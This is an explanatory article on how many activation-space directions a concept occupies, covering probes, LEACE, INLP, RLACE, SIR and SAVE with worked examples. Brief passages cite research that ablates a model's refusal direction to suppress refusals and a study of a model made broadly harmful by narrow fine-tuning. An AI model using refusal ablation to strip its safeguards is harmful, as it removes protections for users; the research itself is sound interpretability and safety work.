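# How many dimensions a concept occupies, and what that means for erasure and steering

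## Concepts, erasure and steering in a model's activations

Concept erasure and activation steering are two ways of editing the internal state of a neural network while it runs, without retraining it. Erasure removes information about a concept, such as the gender of the person a text describes. Steering pushes the network towards or away from a behaviour, such as refusing a request. Researchers who make these edits often assume that a concept lies along one direction in the network's internal space, and they edit only that direction. If the concept occupies several directions, the edit leaves part of it in place. Researchers disagree about how many directions a concept occupies and about what would count as measuring that number.

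### Activations, concepts and probes

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer and token position it holds a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the activation or representation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes the residual stream, the running total that links the layers. Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result back in. An edit to the residual stream at one layer can therefore affect every later layer.

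We can't draw a vector with a thousand coordinates, but the geometry is the same with two. The activation (2, 1) is a point on a sheet of paper, two units right of the origin and one unit up.

In this literature, a concept is a label. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) defines it as the set of possible outcomes of a random variable. One of the paper's data sets consists of short biographies, each labeled with one of two genders and one of 28 professions, so gender is a concept with two values and profession is a concept with 28. The definition is deliberately minimal, relying on the annotators' labels without specifying what gender is.

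To find out whether activations encode a concept, researchers train a probe, a classifier that takes activations as input and predicts the label. A linear probe multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. On the sheet of paper, this means drawing a straight line and assigning one label to each side. A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, can draw curves. Suppose one group of points forms a tight cluster around the origin and the other forms a ring around the cluster. No straight line separates the two groups, but a circle does. If only the nonlinear probe can find a property, the activations may encode it nonlinearly. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) compares the two kinds of probe in this way to study how models encode word forms.

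*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews experiments in which researchers trained probes on randomly shuffled labels. Nonlinear probes often did well on these meaningless labels too, which suggests that they had memorised surface patterns. Belinkov's broader criticism applies to both linear and nonlinear probes. Because the probe is trained separately from the model, its success shows that the information can be extracted from the model's activations, but not whether the model uses it.

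The choice of labels can also determine how well a linear probe works. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers kept the same model but relabelled the squares as "my piece" and "your piece", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth of seven layers.

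### Projection, covariance and whitening

A direction is a vector v of length one. The component of an activation x along v is x·v, the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), then x·v = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2v = (1.2, 1.6) from x leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to v. This operation, called orthogonal projection, moves every point in the plane onto the line through the origin perpendicular to v. It removes differences along v, and repeating it changes nothing.

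A subspace is the set of all points reachable from the origin by scaling and adding a given set of directions. The subspaces of a sheet of paper are the origin, the lines through it and the whole sheet, while a thousand-dimensional space has subspaces of every dimension from 0 to 1,000. To project a five-dimensional subspace out of an activation vector, one picks five mutually perpendicular directions that span the subspace and subtracts the vector's component along each.

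Covariance describes the shape of a cloud of points. Take the four points (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each coordinate has a variance of 2.5, and their covariance is 1.5, which is positive because the two tend to rise and fall together. The cloud is a tilted oval, twice as spread out along the rising diagonal as along the falling one. Whitening stretches and squeezes the space until the spread is the same in every direction, which also leaves the coordinates uncorrelated. Here it halves distances along the rising diagonal, so the points move to (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the corners of a square.

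Whitening loses no information, because it can be reversed, but it does change angles. The horizontal and vertical axes are perpendicular before whitening but not after. An orthogonal projection in the whitened space is therefore a slanted (oblique) projection in the original space.

Covariance also explains why the difference in means and the best linear probe, two natural candidates for "the direction of a concept", can point in different directions. Suppose two groups both have the tilted oval shape above, and the mean of one lies one unit to the right of the other's. The difference in means is (1, 0). The best linear probe for two bell-shaped groups of this kind has weights in the ratio 5 to −3, because it uses the second coordinate to cancel some of the noise in the first. Projecting out the probe's direction leaves about half of the gap between the means.

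### Erasing and steering

Concept erasure means editing activations so that a stated class of probes can no longer predict the concept. In its simplest form it removes each activation's component along v, measured from the average activation μ:

x′ = x − ((x − μ)·v) v

Every activation then has the same coordinate along v, the average, so a probe can't use that coordinate to predict the concept. The usual test of erasure measures leakage, which is how well a newly trained probe predicts the concept after the edit. A claim of erasure has to specify the class of probes, because an edit can stop every linear probe from predicting the concept while a nonlinear probe still predicts it as well as before.

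Directional ablation has almost the same arithmetic and a different purpose. It projects a direction out of the activations in order to suppress a behaviour:

x′ = x − (x·v) v

The missing μ matters because ablation sets the coordinate along v to zero. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that zero is not necessarily a meaningful value for that coordinate. If activations sit near 5 along v for requests that a model answers and near 9 for requests that it refuses, ablation puts an activation further from either group than the groups are from each other. In one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, ablation led to nonsense output.

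Additive steering leaves the existing component alone and adds a multiple of a vector during generation:

x′ = x + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. Researchers most often use the difference in means for v, which is the mean activation with the concept minus the mean activation without it. If the two means are (3, 2) and (1, 1), the steering vector is (2, 1), which can be rescaled to length one. The weights of a linear probe can also serve as v, but *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) reports that they did much worse than activation differences in an earlier attempt to make a model more truthful.

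The procedure takes little data or compute. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed each refusal direction from 32 prompts that called for a refusal and 32 harmless ones. They added the direction at one layer to induce refusals and projected it out at every layer to suppress them.

Erasure and steering are not interchangeable. *Representation Surgery* (2024) contrasts gender with toxicity. A developer may well want a model that cannot tell texts about men from texts about women, but erasing the distinction between toxic and harmless text may remove what the model needs to avoid toxic text.

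Fairness is one reason to make such edits. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports hiring simulations in which realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, led language models to favour some races and genders. Interview rates differed by up to 12%. Neutralising the directions that correlated with race and gender reduced the gaps to under 1% in most cases and under 2.5% in all cases.

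Erasure can also test what a model relies on. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced the method of removing a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations and checking whether the model's predictions change. If they do, the model was probably using the property, provided the edit did not damage something else. Unchanged predictions are harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues warn, the model may hold the same information redundantly or reach the same output in another way. Predictions would also stay the same, misleadingly, if the edit removed only one of several directions that encode the property.

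Steering can also control a model's behaviour. It needs less data than conventional fine-tuning, leaves the model's parameters unchanged and takes little compute to run, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). Its effects can be large. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment on a model that had become broadly harmful after training on a narrow data set. Projecting out a single difference-in-means direction at every layer cut the model's rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%.

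### One concept, one direction

The linear representation hypothesis underlies much of this work. In its simple form, it holds that each concept corresponds to one direction in activation space. Position along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to an activation strengthens the concept. The idea owes much to a 2013 finding that the step from "king" to "queen" in word vectors is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", which suggested a single direction for gender. The name became common much later. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

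The strong version of the hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are directions, has clear counterexamples. Several language models place the days of the week around a circle, which needs two dimensions. On a single line, Sunday and Monday would sit at opposite ends. The weak version, that some features are directions, has plenty of support, but Lee and colleagues object that it is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can say that any counterexample is not one of the "some". They want researchers to specify the model, location in the network, feature and data set for each claim, and whether the model uses the feature or it can merely be decoded from the activations. This seems right, and it means that successful probes and successful steering vectors are evidence for different things.

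Neither kind of success limits how many directions a concept may occupy. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that turns refusals on and off need not be the only structure in the model that matters for refusing. Counting the directions removed during erasure can also give conflicting answers. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applies two erasure methods to the same concept, whether a model's answer is correct, in five language models. It measures the results by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random correct case above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing. One method learns and removes a single direction, which lowered the AUC to between 0.48 and 0.51 in all five models. The other, iterative null-space projection (INLP), fits a probe, removes its direction, refits and repeats. After 32 rounds, the AUC was still between 0.58 and 0.75. Counting removals alone would suggest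 that correctness occupies one direction by the first method and more than 32 by the second.

People can disagree about how many dimensions a concept occupies even when they know exactly where the points are. For example, a sheet of paper might show two clouds with the same number of points, one for inputs with the concept and one for inputs without it. Horizontally, both clouds have a bell-shaped spread with a standard deviation of 1, but the first has a mean of +1 and the second a mean of −1. Vertically, both have a mean of zero, but the standard deviation is 1 for the first and 3 for the second, so the first cloud is round and the second is tall.

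A linear probe that cuts the sheet down the middle is right about 84% of the time. Erasing the horizontal coordinate collapses both clouds onto the vertical axis, with their means at the same point. A new linear probe, trained in the standard way, then ends up with a weight of zero and does no better than chance. *LEACE* (2023) proves that this happens to linear probes whenever the group means coincide. But the clouds still differ in vertical spread, so a nonlinear probe that assigns every point more than two units from the centre to the tall cloud, and the rest to the round one, is right about 73% of the time. The groups therefore differ along two directions, although their means differ along only one.

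Researchers have given three answers to how many directions a concept occupies. The first is that one is enough, at least for a concept with two values, because removing one suitable direction stops every linear probe from detecting the concept, and adding one vector often changes the model's behaviour. The second is that a concept can fill a larger subspace, the smallest one that holds all the information the activations contain about the label, which statisticians call the central subspace. The third is that the number depends on how one counts. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues this for counts like the one from INLP, which can change when the same activations are expressed in other coordinates.

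## The case that one direction is enough

The best argument that one direction is enough comes from *LEACE*, which proves that linear probes cannot predict a concept from a set of activations if and only if every class has the same mean activation. A concept with two values has two class means, and removing one direction is enough to make them equal. After that edit, no linear probe can predict the concept, even if many coordinates originally helped to tell the classes apart.

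### Why equal means defeat linear probes

A linear probe for a concept with k values computes k scores, b + Ax, where x is the activation, A is a matrix with one row of weights per value, and b is a list of constants. Training chooses A and b to minimise the loss, which measures how far the scores are from the correct label. The theorem covers every convex loss, including the losses researchers normally use to train probes. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two sets of scores is never greater than the average of their losses. Activations are linearly guarded when no choice of A achieves a lower expected loss than A = 0, where the probe ignores the activation and gives the same scores every time.

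Suppose that all the class means equal μ. Replacing every score within a class with the class's average score does not raise the average loss, because the loss is convex. With squared error and a correct score of 1, for example, scores of 0.2 and 0.8 have an average loss of 0.34, while two scores of 0.5 have a loss of 0.25. Because the probe is linear, a class's average score is the score at its mean, b + Aμ. That score is the same for every class, so a constant guess does at least as well as the probe. This holds for any A, so no linear probe beats the best constant guess.

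Now suppose that the means differ. Start from the best constant guess, which under cross-entropy (the loss used in logistic regression) gives each class i a probability equal to its frequency pᵢ. The gradient of the expected loss with respect to that class's weights is

pᵢ(μ − μᵢ)

where μᵢ is the class mean and μ is now the mean of all the activations. The gradient is zero only if the two means coincide. Otherwise, moving the weights slightly towards μᵢ − μ lowers the loss, and the probe beats the constant guess. With two equally common classes whose means are (3, 2) and (1, 1), the first useful step for the first class's weights points along (2, 1), the difference in means.

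The theorem applies to loss, but accuracy can behave differently. Suppose one class has nine points at 1 and one at −9, and another has ten points at 0. Both means are 0, so standard training gives a linear probe a weight of zero. But a threshold set by hand at 0.5 puts 19 of the 20 points on the correct side. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, discuss this weakness and propose replacing each mean with a Tukey median, a centre point with as many of the class's points as possible on every side of it. Projecting out the difference between the two medians guarantees that any linear classifier will make at least a certain number of errors.

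The guarantee is weak in high dimensions. For two classes of 7,500 points each in 300 dimensions, it ensures only 25 errors. Haghighatkhah and colleagues also prove that, for some data sets, no single projection can force many more errors, so one direction is not always enough when judged by worst-case accuracy. They found the mean projection effective in practice, and it takes far less computation.

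### From class means to a number of directions

LEACE considers edits of the form r(x) = Px + c, where P is a matrix and c a constant vector. Such an edit achieves linear guardedness exactly when PΣ = 0, where Σ is the matrix of covariances between the activations and the labels. The column of Σ for class i is pᵢ(μᵢ − μ), the class's probability times the gap between its mean activation and the overall mean, so P must send every such gap to zero.

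There are k of these columns, but they add up to zero, so at most k − 1 of them are independent. An edit therefore needs to remove one direction for a concept with two values, and at most 27 for the 28 professions in the biographies data. If the means for "small", "medium" and "large" lie on one line, removing one direction is enough for all three. An edit cannot remove fewer directions than there are independent gaps between the means, because it has to remove every gap.

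The limit of k − 1 comes from the labels, not the neural network, so it would also hold for the heights and weights of two breeds of dog. When a researcher removes one direction and every linear probe for gender fails, the result is not evidence that the model stores gender along one line, because the same thing would happen with any two groups of points.

The number of directions needed can also grow without any change in the concept. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Null It Out* that a probe may fail to predict gender across all the biographies and still succeed among the nurses, because the overall means for each gender can coincide while the means within a profession differ. Haghighatkhah and colleagues therefore computed a separate difference in means for each of the 28 professions when they tested their method on biographies. Making gender undetectable within every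 profession can take up to 28 directions, even though gender has only two values in the data.

### How LEACE edits an activation

Many edits satisfy PΣ = 0, including the useless one that replaces every activation with the same vector. LEACE picks the edit that changes the activations least, as measured by mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

Read from right to left, the formula first subtracts the overall mean μ from the activation x, then whitens the result with the matrix W. The orthogonal projection Q keeps only the part in the subspace spanned by WΣ, the whitened covariances with the label. W⁺ undoes the whitening to give the part of the activation to remove, which the formula then subtracts from x. This requires only means and covariances, with no probe to train.

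For a concept with two values, the formula reduces to

x′ = x − (w·(x − μ)) δ

where δ is the difference in means and w holds the weights of the best least-squares probe, scaled so that w·δ = 1. The two vectors have different jobs. The probe determines how much to subtract, and the difference in means determines the direction of the subtraction.

The two tilted ovals from the earlier covariance example show why this matters. If they contain equally many points and are centred at (−0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0), then δ = (1, 0). The scaling turns the best probe's weights, in the ratio 5 to −3, into w = (1, −0.6). LEACE therefore moves the point (x₁, x₂) to (0.6x₂, x₂), keeping the second coordinate and replacing the first with the value predicted from the second. Setting the first coordinate to zero would also achieve linear guardedness, but the mean squared change would be 2.75 instead of 1.85.

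Setting that coordinate to zero is mean projection, the method that Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested. It projects out the difference in means at a right angle, without whitening:

x′ = x − (x·δ) δ / (δ·δ)

Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, proposed a related method, spectral attribute removal (SAL). It uses singular value decomposition of the matrix Σ to rank perpendicular directions by how strongly the activations along them vary with the label, then projects out the top few. SAL achieves linear guardedness if it removes as many directions as Σ has independent columns. For a two-valued concept coded as a single number, it is the same edit as mean projection.

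One of Shao and colleagues' own results appears to contradict the theorem. They removed gender from GloVe word embeddings, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector. A linear classifier still identified gender perfectly after they removed the first direction, but its accuracy fell to 50.2% after they removed the second. They probably didn't subtract the mean from the vectors first, and their formula is correct only for data with a mean of zero. If the mean was large, the first direction would mostly have captured it, and the difference between the genders would have appeared in the second.

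### Why iterative projection removes dozens of directions

Iterative null-space projection (INLP) removes many directions, which is odd if one is enough. Ravfogel and colleagues introduced INLP in *Null It Out* and ran it for 35 rounds on GloVe embeddings. A linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing 7,500 male-associated words from 7,500 female-associated ones fell from 100% to 49.3%. They concluded that the gender subspace spans "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions".

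The tilted ovals show how a single difference in means can produce a high count of directions. INLP measures the concept with a probe and removes the direction given by the probe's weights. Projecting out (5, −3) leaves about half the gap between the means, and a newly trained probe is still right about 55% of the time, down from 65%. INLP therefore runs again and removes the only direction left, along with everything else in the data, so it has removed two directions when removing one would have been enough.

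A similar mismatch arises in high dimensions, where the gap takes far more rounds to disappear. If the means differ slightly in each of 300 coordinates, a probe can get some information from any of them, but the difference between the means is still one vector.

In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) looked for the projection that leaves a linear predictor with the largest possible loss. For least-squares regression, they proved that the best direction to remove is the covariance between the activations and the label. When the label has two values, this is the direction of the difference in means. INLP's first step removes the direction of the regression weights, which is generally a different direction, so INLP does not find the smallest set of directions to remove.

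They had no such formula for classifiers, so they treated the problem as a game. One player chooses a projection of fixed rank to maximize the loss, and the other trains a linear classifier to minimize it. The method, RLACE, alternates gradient steps between the two players. To make the game tractable, it lets the first player choose from a larger set that includes weighted averages of projections.

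A linear classifier could identify gender with 99.3% accuracy from biographies encoded by BERT, a 2018 language model. Removing one RLACE direction cut this to 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% that comes from always guessing the more common gender. Removing one INLP direction left it at 99.0%. Getting down to 53.2% with INLP required removing about 100 directions, which also lowered accuracy at predicting profession from 79.1% to 71.9%. Profession accuracy was 78.9% after removing the single RLACE direction.

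In the text a model generates, too, gender seemed to occupy either many directions or one, depending on the method used to find them. In GPT-2, a language model from 2019, removing the direction of a classifier trained to distinguish sentences about men from sentences about women barely changed the output. Affecting the model's use of gender required removing more than five such directions. Removing one direction found adversarially, as in RLACE, had a much larger effect, and the model sometimes produced "she" where "he" was appropriate.

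Haghighatkhah and colleagues offer a convincing explanation. INLP often uses a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. When the classes separate cleanly, only the points nearest the boundary determine where it goes. Moving a point deep inside a class can change the class mean without changing the boundary. The classifier's direction therefore separates the classes well but can be a poor one to remove. An adversarial search avoids this problem because it scores a direction by how well a new classifier does after that direction is removed.

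They also compared mean projection with INLP on the GloVe vectors. One projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing two genders to 50.6%, and INLP took 14 rounds to reach about the same level. With neutral words as a third class, two projections matched 12 rounds of INLP. Mean projection also disturbed the embeddings less, changing 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 randomly chosen words, while INLP changed 43.

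INLP's extra rounds improved the match between the embeddings and human judgements of word similarity, but apparently because they left fewer dimensions, whatever those dimensions encoded, and not because they removed subtler traces of gender that the mean misses. The correlation with human judgements rose from 0.373 to 0.489 after 35 rounds of INLP, compared with 0.385 after mean projection. Most of the rise came after linear classifiers had nearly lost the ability to detect gender. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed one mean projection with 34 random projections, the correlation averaged 0.478, and INLP's score fell within the range of those runs.

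The LEACE paper gives a more extreme comparison, using 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT. By the theorem, at most 17 directions need to be removed, and LEACE removed 17. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 directions, and a linear classifier could still do better than guessing the most common tag. In cases like these, a high INLP count mostly measures how badly the probes' directions match the differences between the means.

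### The difference in means as a steering vector

The theorem is about erasure, but a related argument supports steering with one direction. EleutherAI, a research group that helped develop LEACE, published this argument in a blog post with proofs. Suppose a model computes a concept such as truth with a linear function of its activations, with weights β. Researchers want to add a vector of length one that raises the function's output, but they don't know β. Their labels may also be imperfect, because people hold false beliefs or the model uses a slightly different concept from the one the researchers had in mind.

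The argument needs only one further assumption, that the model's function predicts the researchers' labels better than a constant guess does. Then β·δ must be positive, where δ is the difference in means. If β·δ were zero or negative, the function's average output would be no higher for examples with the concept than for those without it, and the reasoning about convex loss would apply again. Conversely, any weights with a positive β·δ beat a constant guess, given suitable scaling and the right added constant.

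Adding the difference in means, δ, therefore always pushes the function's output in the right direction. No other direction does this for every β the assumption allows, so the difference in means has the best worst case. For example, suppose δ = (1, 0) and the steering vector is (0.99, 0.14), about eight degrees away. If β has weights in the ratio 1 to −100, adding this vector pushes the output the wrong way, since 0.99 − 14 is negative.

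This would help to explain why Nguyen and Leng reported better results from activation differences than from probe weights. It is also a reason to expect a difference in means to work for behaviours such as refusal, for which researchers have often used a single direction. But the guarantee covers only the sign of the effect. The assumption allows β·δ to be arbitrarily close to zero, so the push may be too weak to change what the model does. A researcher who knew β would do better to steer along it. The argument also doesn't cover models that compute the concept nonlinearly, or with several functions that feed into different behaviours.

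### One dimension for singular and plural verbs

In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested whether one direction can both hold a concept and control it. The concept was verbal number, the difference between "walks" and "walk". They used LEACE to find a one-dimensional subspace in GPT-2 large and Llama 2, both much less capable than current models. They measured information using the models' own next-word probabilities rather than training another probe.

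Correlations make this measurement difficult. Suppose a model uses "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. The choice of verb then reveals grammatical number, even after an edit has removed the direction that encodes it. To get around this, Guerner and colleagues split each activation into its component along the direction and the remainder, then paired the component from one text with the remainder from another.

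By this measure, removing the direction eliminated 78% of the information about number in GPT-2 large and 76% in Llama 2. The direction alone held 52% and 55%. The test of control replaced an activation's component along the direction with components from texts that called for a singular or a plural verb, then checked which verb form the model assigned a higher probability. The models assigned the requested form a higher probability almost as often as they had the correct form before any edit.

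One direction was enough to control the choice between two verb forms, though it held only about half the information. Guerner and colleagues also conclude that control requires a significant share of the information, but not all of it. A successful steering vector is therefore weak evidence that its direction contains the whole concept.

In the paper's results for sentiment in restaurant reviews, the gap between how much information is lost when a direction is removed and how much the direction holds alone is even larger. In GPT-2 large, removing the direction for a restaurant's ambience eliminated 84% of the information about whether the reviewer liked the ambience, but the direction alone held only 9%.

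The method failed for grammatical gender in French. Removing the direction eliminated 57% of the information, the direction itself held 34%, and replacing the component gave worse accuracy than erasing it. Guerner and colleagues attribute this to the model, a small French version of GPT-2 trained on less data than the English one. In preliminary work, smaller English models had also done worse on verbal number. They may be right, but they tested only one French model, so it's unclear whether the model was too weak or the concept needs more than one direction. More generally, they were unsure why some information remained after erasure. Correlated features could have interfered with LEACE, or the encoding could be nonlinear.

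### Nonlinear probes and later layers

Jin and colleagues distinguish several standards for saying that an edit has removed a concept. Three of them, from weakest to strongest, are that one trained probe fails, that every linear probe fails, and that the activations are statistically independent of the label. A fourth is zero covariance between activations and labels in a sample, which LEACE achieves exactly on the data used to fit it. On new data, the mean activations for different labels will differ slightly, because a sample only estimates the true means.

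The theorem doesn't cover nonlinear probes. Ruling them out would require the representation to be statistically independent of the concept. In practice, nonlinear probes often recover the concept, and Ravfogel and colleagues found this even when a linear probe did no better than chance. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear probe without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

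The later layers of a neural network are nonlinear, so they may recover an erased concept just as a nonlinear probe can. In the earlier example, erasure gives the round cloud and the tall cloud the same mean but leaves their vertical standard deviations at 1 and 3. Suppose the next layer contains a unit that passes on the vertical coordinate when it is positive and outputs zero when it is negative. The unit's average output is about 0.4 for the first cloud and 1.2 for the second. The means differ again, so a linear probe at that layer can predict the label.

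Erasing a concept from one layer therefore does not keep it out of the next. LEACE addresses this with concept scrubbing, which edits the activations at every layer. Each edit changes the activations that later layers receive, so edits fitted separately on the unedited model may fail when applied together. Concept scrubbing instead works from the first layer to the last, fitting each edit to the activations that result from the earlier edits.

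In LLaMA 7B, a 2023 language model, scrubbing part of speech with LEACE raised the error in predicting text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing random subspaces of the same size left the error at 0.69, so the model evidently relied on something in the directions that LEACE removed. Scrubbing with SAL raised the error to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 from guessing each token by its overall frequency. Both methods removed the same number of directions at each layer, but SAL does not use the correlations between coordinates that LEACE uses to preserve the rest of the activation. A researcher who had used only SAL would have overestimated how much the model depends on part of speech.

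## The case that a concept fills a larger subspace

LEACE prevents linear probes from detecting a concept by giving every class the same mean activation, but the classes can still differ in spread or shape. To count those differences, we need a definition of dimension that doesn't depend on any one type of probe. One comes from sufficient dimension reduction, a branch of statistics that looks for a few combinations of the measured variables that contain all the variables' information about an outcome.

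### The central subspace

Let X be an activation and Y its label. Choose d directions and make them the columns of a matrix B, so that BᵀX lists the activation's coordinates along those directions. They span a dimension reduction subspace if

Y ⫫ X | BᵀX

which means that the label is independent of the activation given those d coordinates. Someone who knows only the d coordinates can then predict the label as well as someone who knows the whole activation, whatever kind of probe they use.

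The full activation space always meets this condition, so the interesting subspace is the smallest one that does. *Sufficient Dimension Reduction via Inverse Conditional Mean or Variance Independence* (Liu, Zhang and Li, 2026) gives the standard definition. Under mild conditions, the intersection of all dimension reduction subspaces is itself a dimension reduction subspace. This intersection is called the central subspace, and its dimension is called the structural dimension.

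The mild conditions rule out cases such as a label that is "yes" at the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and "no" at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Position along the rising diagonal determines the label, because only the "no" points sit at zero. Position along the falling diagonal determines it equally well. The two diagonals meet only at the origin, which gives no information about the label, so there is no central subspace. Adding bell-shaped noise to each point restores a central subspace, which is the whole plane because each diagonal now helps correct errors made with the other.

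Real activations can also hold redundant copies of a concept. Naowarat and colleagues measured how well a probe could predict gender inside and outside an estimated subspace. In BERT, the subspace from an ordinary linear probe and the one from LEACE both predicted gender as well as the full activations did. Almost no gender information remained outside the LEACE subspace, but a good deal remained outside the linear probe's subspace. So even if one subspace predicts a concept perfectly, others may too. In HuBERT, a speech model, Naowarat and colleagues found compact subspaces that contained the identity of speech sounds, but none of their five estimators did this for speaker identity when tested on new speakers.

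A weaker target than the central subspace is the central mean subspace, which Tian (2026), in *Sufficient Dimension Reduction via Generalized Stein's Lemma*, describes as the smallest subspace that preserves the average label for each activation:

E[Y | X] = E[Y | BᵀX]

If the label is a toxicity score from 1 to 10, one direction might raise the average score while another leaves the average unchanged but makes the raters disagree more. The central subspace includes both directions, but the central mean subspace includes only the first. In *RECAP*, Tang and Allen (2026) also warn that, when calibrating statistical tests, a method aimed at the mean can miss directions that affect only the variance or the tails of an outcome.

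For a yes/no label coded as 1 and 0, the two subspaces coincide, because the average label is the probability of "yes", which determines the label's whole distribution. The word "mean" can mislead, because the central mean subspace concerns the mean label for a given activation, whereas LEACE uses the mean activation for a given label.

### Estimating it from class means and class spreads

Sliced inverse regression (SIR), which dates from 1991, reverses the usual order of prediction. It tracks how the average activation changes with the label. *A Comparative Study of Five Association Tests Based on CpG Set*, which applies SIR to genetic data, sets out the procedure:

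1. Subtract the overall mean from every activation and whiten the result.
2. Sort the activations into slices by label.
3. Compute the mean mᵢ of the whitened activations in each slice.
4. Find the main directions in which these slice means vary.
5. Convert those directions back to the original coordinates.

A continuous label has to be cut into intervals at the second step, but the classes of a categorical label are already slices, as the tutorial *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for High-Dimensional Regression and Low-Dimensional Embedding* (2021) points out. The fourth step amounts to taking the eigenvectors of the matrix

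M(SIR) = Σᵢ pᵢ mᵢmᵢᵀ

where pᵢ is the share of activations in class i. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. Because whitened data have a variance of 1 in every direction, the eigenvalue here is the fraction of the variance that comes from differences between class means. Directions with an eigenvalue of zero drop out.

With a yes/no label, SIR can find at most one direction. The weighted average of the two whitened class means is zero, so the means lie on opposite sides of the origin on a single line. For k classes, the labels limit SIR to k − 1 directions, just as they limit LEACE.

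Sliced average variance estimation (SAVE), also from 1991, adds information about spread. *Gauss-Christoffel quadrature for inverse regression* (2017) gives it as an algorithm. The whitening and slicing are the same as in SIR, but the next step is to compute the covariance matrix Vᵢ of the whitened activations in each class. The matrix to analyse is then

M(SAVE) = Σᵢ pᵢ (I − Vᵢ)²

where I is the identity matrix, the covariance of the whitened data as a whole. The eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues are again the estimated directions, after conversion back to the original coordinates. SAVE therefore picks out directions in which at least one class has a different spread from the whole data set, or in which the spread of one coordinate is tied to that of another differently in one class.

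The round cloud and the tall cloud from the introduction show how the two methods differ. The clouds differ only in mean along the horizontal coordinate, X₁ (+1 and −1), and only in variance along the vertical coordinate, X₂ (1 and 9). We now add a third coordinate, X₃, which is noise with a variance of 1 in both classes.

Over the two classes together, the variances are 2, 5 and 1. (X₁ gets 1 from the spread within each class and 1 from the gap between the means.) Whitening divides the coordinates by √2, √5 and 1, which gives these values:

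| Coordinate | Whitened class means | Whitened class variances | SIR eigenvalue | SAVE eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.71 and −0.71 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| X₂ | 0 and 0 | 0.2 and 1.8 | 0 | 0.64 |
| X₃ | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |

The SIR matrix is diag(0.5, 0, 0), with one direction, and the SAVE matrix is diag(0.25, 0.64, 0), with two. SAVE is right. The log odds that a point belongs to the first class are

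2x₁ + 1.10 − 0.44x₂²

so both X₁ and X₂ matter and X₃ does not. The structural dimension is two, although the label has only two values.

The SAVE formula needs the square because, along X₂, one class has 0.8 less variance than the whole data set and the other has 0.8 more, so the two differences would otherwise cancel. Without the square, the average of I − Vᵢ in this example is diag(0.5, 0, 0), which is the SIR matrix. This average always equals the SIR matrix, because the total variance of whitened data is the average variance within the classes plus the variance between their means. With unlimited data, SAVE therefore finds every direction that SIR finds.

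The eigenvalues from the two methods don't rank directions by usefulness. SAVE gives X₂ a larger eigenvalue than X₁, but X₁ alone predicts the class with 84% accuracy and X₂ alone with 74%. A researcher who relied on the eigenvalues and removed only SAVE's top direction would leave the linear probe's accuracy unchanged.

SAVE is also poor at detecting small differences between class means. If the classes have equal spreads and a SIR eigenvalue of 0.01, the SAVE eigenvalue is only 0.0001, which sampling noise can easily hide. *Inverse regression for ridge recovery* (2017) reports that SAVE does worse than SIR on small samples, because the class covariances are hard to estimate, and repeats the advice to try both methods. Estimating covariances is considerably difficult for language models, because a class mean in a 1,000-dimensional activation space has 1,000 numbers, while a class covariance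 has about 500,000 distinct ones.

But SAVE isn't limited to k − 1 dimensions. Two classes can differ in spread in every direction, so the structural dimension of a yes/no concept can be anything up to the dimension of the whole space.

### LEACE removes the coordinates that SIR finds

LEACE and SIR come from different fields, but they pick out the same coordinates. The link takes only a few lines to derive.

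Write Σₓ for the covariance matrix of the activations, as distinct from Σ, which holds the covariances between activations and labels. The whitening matrix W satisfies WW = Σₓ⁻¹. Recall from *LEACE* that the column of Σ for class i is pᵢ(μᵢ − μ). Whitening that column gives

pᵢW(μᵢ − μ) = pᵢmᵢ

which is the whitened class mean from SIR, multiplied by a positive number. LEACE projects out the span of these columns in the whitened space. SIR's eigenvectors span the same subspace, because its matrix consists of nothing but the vectors mᵢ.

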